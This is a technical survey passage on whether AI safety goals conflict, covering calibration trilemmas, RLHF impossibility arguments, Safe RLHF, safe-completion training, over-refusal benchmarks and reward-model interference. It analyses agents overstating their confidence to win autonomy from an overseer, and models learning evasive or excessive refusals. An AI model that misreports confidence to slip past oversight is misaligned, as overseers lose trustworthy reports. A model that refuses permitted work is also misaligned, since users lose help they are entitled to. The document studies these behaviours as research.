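An agent gains by overstating whenever its true probability is less than $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ below the threshold. Agents therefore never report anything between about 0.58 and 0.8, and many reports are exactly 0.8.

Distorted reports need not lead to bad decisions, however. If the bonus is only 0.01, an overseer who wants to approve actions with a true probability of at least 0.8 can set the threshold at 0.9. An agent at 0.85 will then accept a penalty of 0.0025 to report 0.9, while an agent at 0.75 would face a penalty of 0.0225, more than the bonus, and so reports honestly. The overseer approves exactly the right actions even though some of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works when every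 task carries the same reward, the agent never switches to a safer action, and the required threshold does not exceed 1. A bonus of 0.05 would require a threshold of 1.02. Even if the overseer demands a report of 1, an agent at 0.78 will accept a penalty of 0.048 to give one, and the overseer will approve an action it should have refused.

The trilemma also depends on a strict definition of calibration. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 70% chance on the rest. If it reports 82.5% every time, it will pass the usual calibration test, which compares average confidence with the success rate, because it succeeds on 82.5% of tasks overall. It will also clear the 0.8 threshold every time while taking the most helpful action. Lovén and colleagues rule this out by requiring the right probability on each task, because an overseer learns nothing about a particular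 action from a constant report. That requirement is reasonable, but the impossibility result doesn't hold under the weaker kind of calibration, which is more commonly measured.

### Does training push a model towards the inflated report?

Training may never find an inflated report, even if that report is optimal. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score and with symmetric random variation in the reports, the policy gradient at the honest report points towards higher reports. But with a sharp threshold, an honest agent that tries only tiny changes gets no extra bonus and can remain honest. It can discover the bonus only by trying reports near the threshold.

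Ordinary RLHF and constitutional AI fall outside this analysis because neither trains a model on a proper scoring rule. Lovén and colleagues instead attribute overconfidence in RLHF models to the tendency of raters, and so of reward models, to favour confident-sounding answers. A better reward model could fix that. If a developer adds a Brier penalty to such a reward, however, both terms affect the same report, and the calculation above applies. The two training signals then conflict, but the conflict could vanish if raters marked down false confidence.

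To test the predictions, the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, 40 arithmetic tasks, 30 factual questions and 30 coding tasks. They used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 answers to each task and selecting the one with the best combination of Brier score and approval bonus. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Asking the model to state its confidence had proved useless in an earlier run, where 93% of the selected answers claimed complete certainty. They tested 540 configurations, combining six sample sizes, six bonus weights, three thresholds and five random seeds.

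Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the average Brier error by 50% compared with taking a single answer. With the bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration, the error was 41% higher than without the bonus. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold of 0.7. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below that threshold, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single answers. All five of the paper's predictions held on this model and on two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

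The experiment is weaker evidence about training than the number of configurations suggests. The researchers never changed the model's weights. They wrote the bonus into the selection formula and gave the selector the correct answers, so a shift towards answers above the threshold was close to guaranteed. Selecting answers at random removed the pile-up above the threshold, which supports the explanation. But confidence was still inflated mainly on the harder tasks, so that predicted result is weak evidence about the bonus's effect. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether the same patterns appear in models trained with reinforcement learning.

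### Two ways out

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy to keep helpfulness and calibration. If 30% of tasks fall below the threshold, the agent acts alone on at most 70%.

With commitment, the agent must report its confidence truthfully and hand over any task on which that confidence is too low. A trusted person or a more capable system then completes the task, so the user loses nothing if the substitute is good enough. Something must enforce the commitment, because the agent would still gain by exaggerating. Detecting exaggeration afterwards takes a lot of data. By the paper's formula, about 600 observed outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points with error rates of 5%.

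With separation of roles, one component chooses the action and another, the critic, reports the confidence. Developers train the critic on the Brier score alone, with no added bonus, so it scores best by reporting its true estimate. The overseer blocks tasks whose reported confidence is below the threshold. However, the critic needs as much information about the chance of success as the component that acts. If its estimates are noisy, the share of actions that the overseer wrongly allows grows in proportion to the noise.

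The second remedy is directly relevant to whether safety signals can coexist. A component has an incentive to exaggerate when it receives both the calibration score and the autonomy bonus for the same report. Giving the score and the bonus to different components removes that incentive, but the overseer still refuses some tasks and the trilemma still holds.

### Representativeness, tractability and robustness

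In a position paper, *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, stay computationally tractable and be robust all at once. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. A separate work, *The Alignment Trilemma*, uses the same name for an unrelated framework of direct alignment, capability preservation and meta-alignment.

The paper gives each property a formal definition. A policy $\pi$ is representative to within $\varepsilon$ if

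$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{h}[V_h(\pi)] - \hat V(\pi)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on the policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate from the reward model. Training is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A policy is robust to within $\delta$ if its average value stays acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$ when conditions change or somebody tampers with the inputs.

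Sahoo and colleagues say they prove that achieving both representativeness and robustness requires a number of operations that grows like $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. At $d = 50$, that is about a million billion. Although the paper defines its terms formally, it labels its central claim an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and argues for it by discussing each pair of properties, without deriving the bound. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" that rely on worst-case reasoning.

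Much of that argument depends on whether a system must handle every context separately. If it must, it follows almost immediately that the resources required grow exponentially. A model that generalises from the contexts it has seen may not need to handle every context separately, and the paper does not prove that such generalisation fails.

The definition of representativeness is also easier to satisfy than the word implies, because it requires only an accurate estimate of an average. If everyone rates a policy between 0 and 1, then by a standard statistical bound, about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the population size. The estimate can be accurate even if a minority strongly dislikes the policy. Finding a policy that serves everyone well is much harder than estimating one policy's average rating, but the theorem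 would have to be about that search to capture the difficulty.

The practical worry is still plausible because RLHF developers often rely on a small, fairly similar group of annotators, and one reward score can hide disagreement among them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites formal work in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, showing that no method of combining preferences satisfies certain natural conditions of fairness and independence under realistic limits on learning. These results concern conflicts between people, which would remain even if RLHF were the only technique in use.

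Even a complete proof of the RLHF trilemma would not show that its goals are incompatible in principle. Tractability is a practical limit, so a representative and robust model could exist but take too much computation to find. Sahoo and colleagues say that constitutional AI might face different trade-offs, although they expect similar ones.

### Optimisation, value capture and generalisation

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, proposes another triple. No method based on feedback, according to this trilemma, can guarantee arbitrarily strong optimisation, perfect capture of human values and reliable generalisation to new conditions. The analysis starts from the gap between the reward model's score $r$ and the true value $U$ of a response. Let $s$ stand for the strength of optimisation, which is $1/\beta$ in the RLHF objective, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger $s$. Leaving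 aside noise in the reward model, the gap for a given prompt changes as

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r-U] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(r-U,\;r)$$

If the responses that the reward model overrates tend to be the ones it scores highly, stronger optimisation provably widens the gap between the scores and the responses' actual quality. This explains why over-optimisation happens.

The proof of the trilemma then goes wrong because Gaikwad lets $s$ grow without limit, although the proof relies on a lower bound for the gap that holds only when $s$ is small. Apart from some fixed terms, the bound has the form $as - cs^2$. Gaikwad says that the linear term dominates as $s$ grows, but the squared term does. For instance, $0.1s - 0.01s^2$ peaks at 0.25 when $s = 5$ and is negative once $s$ passes 10, where the bound no longer shows that a gap exists. The paper elsewhere concludes that the gap can grow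 to infinity, but it also assumes that $r$ and $U$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1.

The trilemma's stated condition is only that the reward model is sometimes wrong, but the proof also requires the model to overrate the responses it scores highly. A reward model that scored every response at half its true value would be wrong almost everywhere, yet training hard against it would still lead to the best responses. Errors matter only if they change the ranking near the top. Gaikwad is more cautious in the abstract than in the theorem, and calls the contribution "not a definitive impossibility theorem".

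Eleven days later, Gaikwad posted a revised version whose abstract states a different result. Suppose human feedback is biased with strength $\varepsilon$ on a fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. Any learning algorithm then needs exponentially many samples to distinguish two possible true reward functions that differ only in those contexts. If something identifies the contexts where feedback is unreliable, on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ queries are enough. With a bias of 0.2 on 5% of contexts, that is about 500 queries, up to a constant factor. This result counts against relying on RLHF alone and favours adding a second technique, provided that technique can find where the human feedback is biased.

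The original paper also classifies methods by which of the three properties they achieve, crediting RLHF with only strong optimisation and constitutional AI with only value capture. It bases this on experiments that cost under $250 in total. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that uses almost the same three properties, treats them as "an engineering checklist, not as an impossibility result". It does not give either method a fixed classification, because that would require measuring each one under a common protocol.

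### Can conflicting goals show that techniques conflict?

These papers show that certain safety goals cannot all be met, but they don't show that RLHF, constitutional AI, process supervision and interpretability cannot all work on the same model. That would follow if each technique worked only when it fully met one of those goals, and none of the papers supports that premise.

The techniques do not match the goals one to one. Developers can use RLHF to reward helpfulness, caution or honest expressions of doubt, depending on what they ask raters to prefer. They can also write constitutional AI principles that cover any of these. Process supervision targets correct reasoning steps, which are not a goal in any of the trilemmas. Interpretability can help to check several goals at once.

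A technique can be useful without fully meeting its goal. The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma shows that an agent cannot maximise helpfulness, calibration and autonomy all at once. But if only 5% of tasks fall below the approval threshold, an agent can be fully helpful in its choices, perfectly calibrated and autonomous on the other 95%, and a developer might reasonably accept that. To prove that the techniques exclude one another, a theorem would have to show that even the best possible compromise falls short of what safety requires in a given application.

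A trilemma is also weak evidence that any two techniques conflict. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can fully meet any two of their goals, given a simple threshold and a sufficiently reliable action available for every task. Even if each goal did belong to one technique, any two of those techniques would be compatible in that setting.

The mathematics of scoring rules applies to safety techniques only when two training signals reward the same output and one of them depends on being the only reward. A calibration score combined with a reward for sounding confident meets this condition. An RLHF reward for the final answer and a process reward for the reasoning do not necessarily meet it, because they score different text, though they may still affect each other through shared weights. Interpretability might help keep the critic separate from the acting model. Lovén and colleagues point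 to evidence that language models have internal states correlated with uncertainty, so a probe of those states could in theory inform the critic. Nobody has shown that such a probe would be accurate enough, and the overseer would have to keep the probe's readings out of the acting model's reward.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* comes closest to a result about techniques. It analyses filters with limited computing power combined with post-training that preserves support, meaning that every response the original model could give remains possible. KL-penalised RLHF has this property at its optimum because it only rescales the original probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, a harmful response with an original probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward ten points below the alternatives falls to about 1 in 22 million, but never to zero. The filter may then miss some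 of the harmful responses that remain. This limits what the two safeguards can guarantee together, but it does not imply that either makes the other worse.

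## Do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in RLHF and constitutional AI?

The impossibility proofs concern idealised agents, but researchers have measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in real models since April 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate human preferences for the two goals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For helpfulness, the workers asked a model for help with ordinary writing and questions and picked the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one.

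The researchers then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two datasets. Reward models trained on only one dataset scored far below 50% accuracy on the other. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a much lower score means the two datasets reward opposite things. Helpfulness data trains a reward model to favour the fuller answer, which is the wrong choice when a user asks for help robbing a bank.

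Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, especially the large ones. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and can then apply a different standard to each. Context was also the remedy in the earlier single-weight example. However, separating the requests was easier here than it would be in real use, because the two datasets came from different conversations and the prompt often indicated which standard applied.

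The conflict is also fairly specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a third dataset, of preferences between summaries, did not reduce the accuracy of large reward models on any of the tasks.

### Why a blunt refusal scores so well

Early in the project, many of the trained policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model can probably score very well on harmlessness just by recognising hostile prompts and answering each one with "I can't answer that". Being helpful takes much more skill, so a policy learns it more slowly.

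The researchers' data collection method made this worse. Workers always picked the more harmful response, so the conversation continued from it and the labels recorded only what to avoid. After the first turn, the reward model's training data contained no sophisticated replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted something closer to what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

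Eight months later, in the constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues made this kind of reply an explicit aim. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the helpful-only model suggested taking small items at busy times of day. After one round of self-critique, it advised against theft and mentioned assistance programmes and food banks. The researchers also told the crowdworkers who compared finished models to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. By these workers' ratings, models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both goals, and they were almost never evasive.

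The frontier had moved, but the instructions to raters had also changed. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only model and the model trained on both goals was much smaller than in April. The harmlessness score of the model trained on both goals even fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Its reward model had learned from the old labels, which likely favoured evasion, while the new raters marked evasion down. The comparison is therefore good evidence that rewarding explained refusals works, but weak evidence that an AI judge is better than human judges, because nobody trained an RLHF model on human labels collected under the new instructions.

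Constitutional AI did not remove the trade-off either. With each round of revision, the responses scored higher on harmlessness and lower on pure helpfulness. When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting model seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

### When written principles and human raters disagree

The 2022 form of constitutional AI changes only who judges harmlessness, so it can conflict with RLHF only if human and AI judges label the same kind of response differently.

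Suppose response A to the grocery question is a one-line refusal, and response B explains the objection and mentions food banks. Human raters who consider any engagement risky choose B 30% of the time. An AI judge with the principle about what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say gives B a probability of 90%. If a developer trains one reward model on $n_H$ human labels and $n_A$ AI labels for such pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

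$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{0.3\,n_H + 0.9\,n_A}{n_H + n_A}$$

The last column of the table gives the effect on the optimal policy when the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$.

| Labels in the training set | Predicted preference for B | $r_B - r_A$ | Change in the odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 30% | −0.85 | Divided by about 4,800 |
| Three human labels for each AI label | 45% | −0.20 | Divided by about 7 |
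| Equal numbers | 60% | 0.41 | Multiplied by about 58 |
| AI only | 90% | 2.20 | Multiplied by about 3.5 billion |

This process does not flag disagreements between the raters and the principle. The reward model averages their labels, so it favours the response preferred by whichever judge supplied more of them, and optimisation turns a mild preference into a strong one. A developer who collects more of one kind of label therefore favours that judge, even without meaning to.

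Relying entirely on principles does not guarantee consistent judgements. For each comparison in their AI feedback, Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random. The model might be told to choose the more "family-friendly" response, which could favour A, or to avoid replies that are too preachy. Human judgements are no more consistent. In the April study, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

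### Weighted sums and constraints

The simplest way to combine the goals is to subtract a multiple of a harm score from a helpfulness score, $R - \nu C$, and fix $\nu$ before training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm and collected separate labels for the two goals. Crowdworkers marked whether each response was safe in all 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the noise in ordinary preference data therefore comes from asking each rater to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness on their own.

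Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness labels. An extra term in the cost model's loss pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a threshold $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a compact statement of the problem and its Lagrangian, the function that turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty:

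$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}(\phi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\,(C - d)\big], \quad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and updating the multiplier $\lambda$, which rises if the average cost is above the threshold and falls if it is below.

On the earlier scale from refusal ($x = -1$) to complete answer ($x = 1$), suppose the reward is $-(x-1)^2$, the cost is $x$ and the cost threshold is 0.2. The best response for a given $\lambda$ is then $x = 1 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0$ the model answers completely and exceeds the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises until it reaches 1.6, where $x = 0.2$. A fixed weight of 1 would give $x = 0.5$, which is over the threshold, and a fixed weight of 4 would give an outright refusal. A fixed weight of 1.6 would give the same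 answer as the constraint. In this example, the constraint selects the point on the frontier that meets the threshold, without moving the frontier itself, and relaxes the penalty if the model later becomes safer.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds of Safe RLHF, adding prompts from their own attacks on the model after the first round. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model much more helpful, by 364 points on an Elo scale. These gains do not show that the goals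 are compatible, because Alpaca-7B started far enough inside the trade-off frontier to improve on both.

A limit on the average cost also allows individual responses with high costs. Nine responses with a cost of $-1$ can offset a tenth with a cost of 9, even if the tenth is the only one that matters. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every response but switched to the average because the original limit was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Later methods have tried to tighten the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

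### A training step that avoids the conflict

Chen and colleagues keep the goals separate right up to the training step. Their method, Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives (RACO), dispenses with reward models and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs themselves. Each objective $i$ has its own loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

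where $y_i^+$ is the response that wins on that objective and $y_i^-$ the one that loses. The same two responses can swap places between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each loss on a batch of pairs.
2. Combine the gradients with the developer's chosen weights, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Ordinary weighted training would use this direction as it is.
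3. Find the mixture $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, with non-negative $p_i$ that add up to one, that minimises $G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$. This mixture favours the objective that $g_0$ serves worst. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
4. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the developer's weight $w_i$ to $w_i$, and call the resulting mixture $\tilde G$.
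5. Move the model's weights a small distance against $g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\tilde G/\lVert\tilde G\rVert$.

The clipping in step 4 is new. The rest is essentially conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from 2021. To see what the clipping is for, suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$ for helpfulness and $(-1,1)$ for harmlessness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and $c = 0.8$. Step 3 then gives $p \approx (0.22, 0.78)$, which clipping reduces to $(0.22, 0.20)$. The table shows how fast each loss falls at the start of the step.

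| Direction | Fall in helpfulness loss | Fall in harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | −0.40 (the loss rises) |
| Correction without clipping | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correction with clipping | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Optimising the weighted sum worsens harmlessness, the less important goal. The unclipped correction improves both goals equally, even though the developer decided that helpfulness matters four times as much. With clipping, both losses fall and helpfulness keeps its priority.

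Chen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, any point RACO converges to is Pareto critical and is also a critical point of the weighted loss. In theory, its advantage over minimising that loss directly must therefore come from the path it takes during training or from which critical point it reaches. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from random batches, and a Pareto-critical point need not lie on the true Pareto frontier.

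The researchers tested safety on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. RACO generally reached better combinations of the two scores than two rival methods. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared the responses. When training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and less than half in three of eight match-ups. At high harmlessness weights there was still a trade-off, with RACO scoring slightly lower on harmlessness but much higher on helpfulness than the methods that pushed harmlessness hardest.

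Llama 3 was used only in the summarisation tests. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and brevity favoured opposite responses in those pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality score of Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved brevity. This result demonstrates RACO more clearly than the safety results do, but it provides little evidence about harm.

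### Safe completions change the target

Weighted sums, constraints and gradient corrections all use the two scores as given, but OpenAI changed what one of them measures. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a problem with training a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

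Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. One reward model gives it a safety score $s$ and another a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by giving reasons for a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Here are some invented scores for the grocery question.

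| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed advice on stealing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A vague overview of shoplifting methods, borderline under the policy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| An explained refusal that mentions food banks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

If the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a clearly unsafe response scores low however helpful it is, which a weighted sum cannot guarantee. But the product is not a strict constraint. A borderline response can still score higher than a blunt refusal, so the method depends on the model finding a response that is better than both.

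Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and its share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated the two models equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. However, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the additional failures were mild.

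Part of the improvement comes from the new definition of helpfulness. The largest gain in the automatic grades, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where the grading rubric gives credit for suitable alternatives and almost none for a bare refusal. But the human reviewers could apply their own idea of helpfulness and reached a similar verdict, so the rubric doesn't explain all of the gain.

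### How much of the conflict lies in the goals?

If safety always reduced helpfulness, models that refuse harmful requests more often would also refuse harmless ones more often (over-refusal). *SSP-Bench* (2026) found this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two refusal rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such pattern in 72 models, as the correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

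Both results make sense if a model in effect gives each request a danger score and refuses those above some threshold. Suppose harmful requests score, on average, two standard deviations higher than harmless ones. A threshold halfway between the two averages refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to the harmless average refuses 98% of harmful requests, but also 50% of harmless ones. If the model learns to separate the averages by three standard deviations, the halfway threshold refuses 93% of harmful requests and only 7% of harmless ones. Helpfulness and harmlessness will therefore trade off strongly across models that differ mainly in their thresholds, but may not trade off at all across models that differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

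This also explains why the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) scored models on biology prompts with Youden's J, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J was close to zero, about what refusing at random would achieve. Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. Many current models also seem to have very cautious thresholds for some tasks. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stop before acting when they should, models wrongly held back at 28.1% of opportunities and wrongly went ahead at 1.0%.

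Most of the conflict that researchers measured in 2022 therefore seems to come from the data and the scoring. It shrank when models were larger, when raters stopped rewarding evasion and when explained refusals earned credit in helpfulness scores, and none of these changes required accepting more harm.

Two kinds of conflict remain. In the first, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by definition. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The response that follows the instruction more fully is labelled more helpful but also more harmful, so no training method can satisfy both labels. Safe-completion training avoids this only by counting a good refusal as helpful, and the user would presumably disagree. The conflict is real but easy to settle, because few people would mind losing this kind of help.

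Ambiguous requests are harder. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. It scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 1, counting unsafe responses as 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, although the malicious prompts keep every model's average well below 1. Among responses that were safe for both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task, the ambiguous wording lowered helpfulness by only 0.04. Most of the loss on ambiguous prompts came from unsafe answers rather than overly cautious ones.

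Training could still be improved here. Safe-completion training teaches models to answer some risky questions in general terms, but such answers were often unsafe, because even an abstract answer can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. But a safer task doesn't help an honest user who needs the dangerous detail, so the limit from the locksmith and burglar example still applies in that case.

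## Do safety objectives interfere through shared representations?

Clearer labels and better scoring remove much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but one network still has to produce both behaviours. If both depend on the same parts of the network, training one could damage the other even when the data is consistent. Researchers have looked for this interference by comparing the internal activity of models trained on different objectives, and have tried to prevent it by keeping the weight changes for each objective separate.

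### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activations. A feature is a property the network represents, such as "this request is dangerous". Networks often represent a feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, so two features can use the same neurons without interfering. For example, the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both use two neurons, but their dot product is 0, so a later layer can read either one without picking up the other. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6, so a layer reading the first also picks up 60% of the second. Interference between features depends on the dot product of their directions, not on how many neurons they share.

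In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so three features must overlap. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, the reading of A is 1 and the readings of B and C are −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. If B is also active with strength 1, the readings of A and B are both 0.5.

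Superposition causes little interference when features rarely occur together. Most requests are either clearly ordinary or clearly dangerous, so the features behind helpfulness and harmlessness could share space with little effect on each other. They would interfere on requests that activate both, such as a question about the lethal dose of a medicine.

### What happens when one reward model learns both objectives?

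Tanwar and Atanasova tested for interference in reward models. They started from six small pretrained models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 54 reward models.

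The mixed models were less accurate than the specialists on held-out comparisons of the kind they were trained on. In SmolLM2, the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two specialists shrank as the models grew, from about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 showed no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 4 and 6 points from the smallest size to the largest. The SmolLM2 trend matches Bai and colleagues' result at larger sizes.

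Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks. They defined behavioural retention as the share of the specialists' correct answers that the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of questions that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models answer correctly. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks, which the researchers considered low. The first four rows below show the tasks with the highest and lowest retention in each group. XSTest checks whether a model can distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones that sound alarming.

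| Task | Helpfulness model, % correct | Harmlessness model, % correct | Mixed model, % correct | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary instructions) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (misleading answers) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.24 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 0.87 |
| Do Not Answer (requests to refuse) | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 0.33 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
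| XSTest, should respond | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.68 |

### Does low retention mean that behaviour was lost?

Retention is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a specialist's lucky guesses count as behaviour to be retained. If three models guess at random between two responses, at least one of the first two is right on 75% of questions, and the third is right on half of those. The third model's retention is therefore 0.5, even though no model had learned anything that could be lost.

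Low retention is mostly another way of reporting the mixed models' low accuracy. If a mixed model's correct answers are unrelated to the specialists', its retention equals its accuracy. The mixed models averaged 50.5% accuracy on helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on harmlessness tasks, and their retention was only about 6 points and 1 point higher, respectively. Retention also equals accuracy when the two specialists always disagree on a two-choice task, because one of them is then right on every question. The specialists in the table come close to this, since one is usually right where the other is wrong.

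The XSTest results even suggest that joint training helped the mixed reward model distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. The harmlessness model prefers a refusal for 98.7% of dangerous prompts, but also for 94.2% of safe ones. Its Youden's J, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination, is therefore only 0.04, compared with 0.03 for the helpfulness model and 0.50 for the mixed model.

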